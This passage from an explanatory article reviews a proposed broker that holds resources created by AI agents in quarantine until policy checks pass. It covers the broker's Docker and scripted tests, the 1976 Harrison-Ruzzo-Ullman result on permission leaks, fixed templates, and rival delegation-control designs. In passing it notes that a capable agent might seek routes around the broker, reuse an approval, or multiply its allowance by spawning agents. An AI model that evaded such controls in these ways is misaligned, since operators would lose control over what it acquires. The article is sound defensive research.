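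The system accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. A rejection counted only if it happened at the expected stage and for the expected reason, so a system could not pass by refusing things at random. Twenty-five rejections came at activation, five at delivery and ten when the agent tried to use the resource. A second program, written separately to check the records, reached the same result for every decision and detected all 89 records that Zhu and Wang had tampered with.

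Zhu and Wang also ran six simpler checks on the same 60 sequences, including one that tested only the amount paid, and all six accepted every sequence. This illustrates the argument about identical records, but it doesn't measure how often real payment or login systems fail, because Zhu and Wang wrote the sequences to satisfy those checks.

### Eighteen cases with Docker

The second main test created real containers. Zhu and Wang took the parts of OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini coding tools that send requests to outside tools, and ran nine cases with each, one harmless and eight unsafe. Only the broker could send commands to Docker. It created each container without starting it, inspected its settings, went through the activation steps, inspected it again and then started it.

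| Case, run once with each tool | Containers created | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 2 | Both started |
| Unregistered tool, missing context or altered request | 0 | Refused before creation |
| No permit, altered permit, outdated policy or changed container settings | 8 | None started |
| Second use of a start certificate | 2 | Both started once; second start refused |

None of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorized start request. The last row matters most for an agent that decides for itself how to proceed, because in that case the agent starts with a valid approval and tries to use it twice.

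The trial didn't use a language model, however. The requests came from a script, and the containers had no network connection, no added privileges and no access to the host's files. The trial didn't use a cloud provider either, so it didn't test whether a resolver can work out what a real cloud role allows, or whether a server can stay harmless while it waits for approval. Zhu and Wang say the trial shows that the broker checked each request before sending it to Docker, but doesn't show the indivisible step their proofs require.

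There were also only 16 cases. If they had been a random sample of attacks, zero failures would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17% at the 95% confidence level. But the cases covered only failures that two people had thought of in advance, and a capable agent would look for others, starting with routes that avoid the broker.

An earlier experiment by the same pair suggests how much real models could change the results. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) tested a related system that compares an agent's actions with what the user asked for. None of 198 unsafe attempts succeeded, although the system accepted 40 drafts that didn't match the user's intent. But none of the 108 harmless trials met the strict standard for completion, and only 36 produced any approved output. A system can block unsafe actions simply by approving very little. The perfect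 score on harmless orders in September is therefore weak evidence that real agents could get their work done.

Zhu and Wang work for Accentrust, a company in Vancouver, and also list university affiliations. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names Accentrust as a steward of a protocol for controlling what agents do with tools. The September proposal would decide which resources a gate of that type may accept, so the company has an interest in persuading people that the gap exists. The logical argument for the gap doesn't depend on who makes it, but the test results would be more convincing if someone else repeated them. The separate checking program guards against bugs in the first program more than against blind spots the two share.

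### The 1976 result behind the restrictions

The broker accepts only resource types registered in advance, each with a finite set of rules for what it can produce. Zhu and Wang cite a theoretical reason for not attempting the general problem.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) describes permissions as a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is something it might have access to, and each cell lists the rights that the row's user or program has to the column's item. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present before it adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. A right leaks if a command enters it in a cell that didn't already contain it.

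Before letting an agent read a database, an operator might want to know whether any sequence of commands could pass that right to someone else. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system.

The proof makes the table imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each program in the table represents one cell of the tape, and its rights record the symbol there. Commands change the rights as the machine changes its symbols, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates another program. One right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state. Since no algorithm can predict this for every Turing machine, none can predict every leak.

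The proof relies on commands that create things to supply the endless tape. Without those commands, an algorithm can always find the answer, but Harrison and colleagues proved that the question is still as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The time required probably grows exponentially with the size of the table. They add that capping the number of objects doesn't make the question easy either. So banning creation makes leaks predictable in principle, though perhaps not in practice if the remaining permissions are complicated.

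In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected two errors in the paper. Neither error affects the main result, which they extended to other definitions of a leak.

The result rules out a single method for all systems, but a well-chosen system may still have one. According to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in the same year in which finding the answer takes time proportional to the system's size. Zhu and Wang also restrict their system. Their broker only has to decide whether the next activation would break the policy, and refuse it if so, which is easier than predicting every possible future.

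### Forbidding creation, or offering fixed templates

The simplest way for an operator to avoid most of this machinery is to forbid the agent to create or acquire anything. The operator still has to enforce the ban at every service the agent can reach, but nobody has to write a resolver or maintain a graph. The ban also prevents the agent from building and testing containers, or giving each part of a job its own sandbox with narrow permissions.

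A less drastic rule is to offer fixed templates. An administrator might prepare three types of machine, each with a set role, network policy and software image, and let the agent choose among them but not change them. A template can meet Zhu and Wang's condition for skipping inspection, which is a reliable upper limit, but only if the provider delivers what the template specifies and nobody later widens the role.

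| Rule | Machine with administrator rights | Four free workers | Refunded credential | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No creation | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | The agent can't do some ordinary work |
| Fixed templates | Prevented if the template's limits hold | Needs a limit on the number | Needs a count that ignores refunds | Unusual tasks wait for an administrator |
| The broker | Stays in quarantine | One becomes active | A second one stays in quarantine | A resolver for each kind of resource, and control of every route |

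The broker needs little computing time but substantial engineering. On a laptop-class processor, a complete scripted sequence took a median of two milliseconds, not counting disk, network or provider delays. Zhu and Wang listed 39 facts that a broker needs for activation and looked for each one in 32 pieces of public protocols and benchmarks. In 1,230 of the 1,248 combinations, the fact was unavailable. Each piece was too small to be expected to cover everything, but even all the pieces for one kind of resource were not enough together. Somebody would have to write the missing connections to each provider and keep them up to date.

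For agents that use one cloud and need only a few kinds of machine, templates with a limit on the number of machines look like the better choice. They can also prevent some forbidden combinations if the operator gives each task either the reading template or the publishing one. The broker is more useful when agents buy from many companies, as Stripe Projects allows, because nobody can prepare a template for every service in a large catalog. But resources from those companies would also be the hardest to hold in quarantine.

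### Rival proposals

Nobody appears to have published a critique of the proposal by early December 2026, but several related designs exist. Most of them control how an agent passes on authority it already has.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) requires the permissions an agent grants a subagent to stay within its own in five respects: purpose, data, operations, destinations and the number of further handoffs. If an agent may send results only to the user and to internal systems, it can't let a subagent send them to an outside address. The system rejects that grant before the subagent receives any work. Applying the same check to a server from an outside provider would first require establishing what the server can do.

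*Bounded Agents* (2026) adds a list of forbidden pairs of actions. When one agent delegates to another, the permitted resources and actions can only shrink, and the list can only grow. The list could express a rule that an agent may read or publish, but not both. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) similarly proves that an agent can't exceed the limit set by its chain of delegation, but it assumes the delegation records are authentic.

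In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), an agent's authority can vary over time but never rise above a fixed ceiling. The monitor may overestimate what the agent can do but must not underestimate it. Zhu and Wang apply the same principle to their resolver.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires the budgets of an agent's children to add up to no more than the parent has left. That would stop an agent from multiplying its allowance by starting more agents. Any broker also faces the problem that an agent that has lost its connection may not learn at once that its authority has been revoked. The paper suggests issuing high-risk permissions for short periods and checking them online.

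Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* proposes checking every action against the task and everything the agents working on it have already accessed. This history can only reduce what the agents are allowed to do. For example, an agent that had read confidential files might lose the right to publish, even if it had acquired no new resources.

*KedgeFlow* (2026) covers a case that Zhu and Wang leave out of their safety rules. A service runs on three machines and needs two. Two agents each get approval to take a different machine out of service. Either action is safe alone, but together they leave only one machine running. KedgeFlow freezes the details of each request, issues authority for exactly that action and makes both agents draw on a shared allowance, so the second request would fail. Its evaluation used prepared stand-ins for the approval steps, so it also doesn't show how well such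 a system would work with real approvals.
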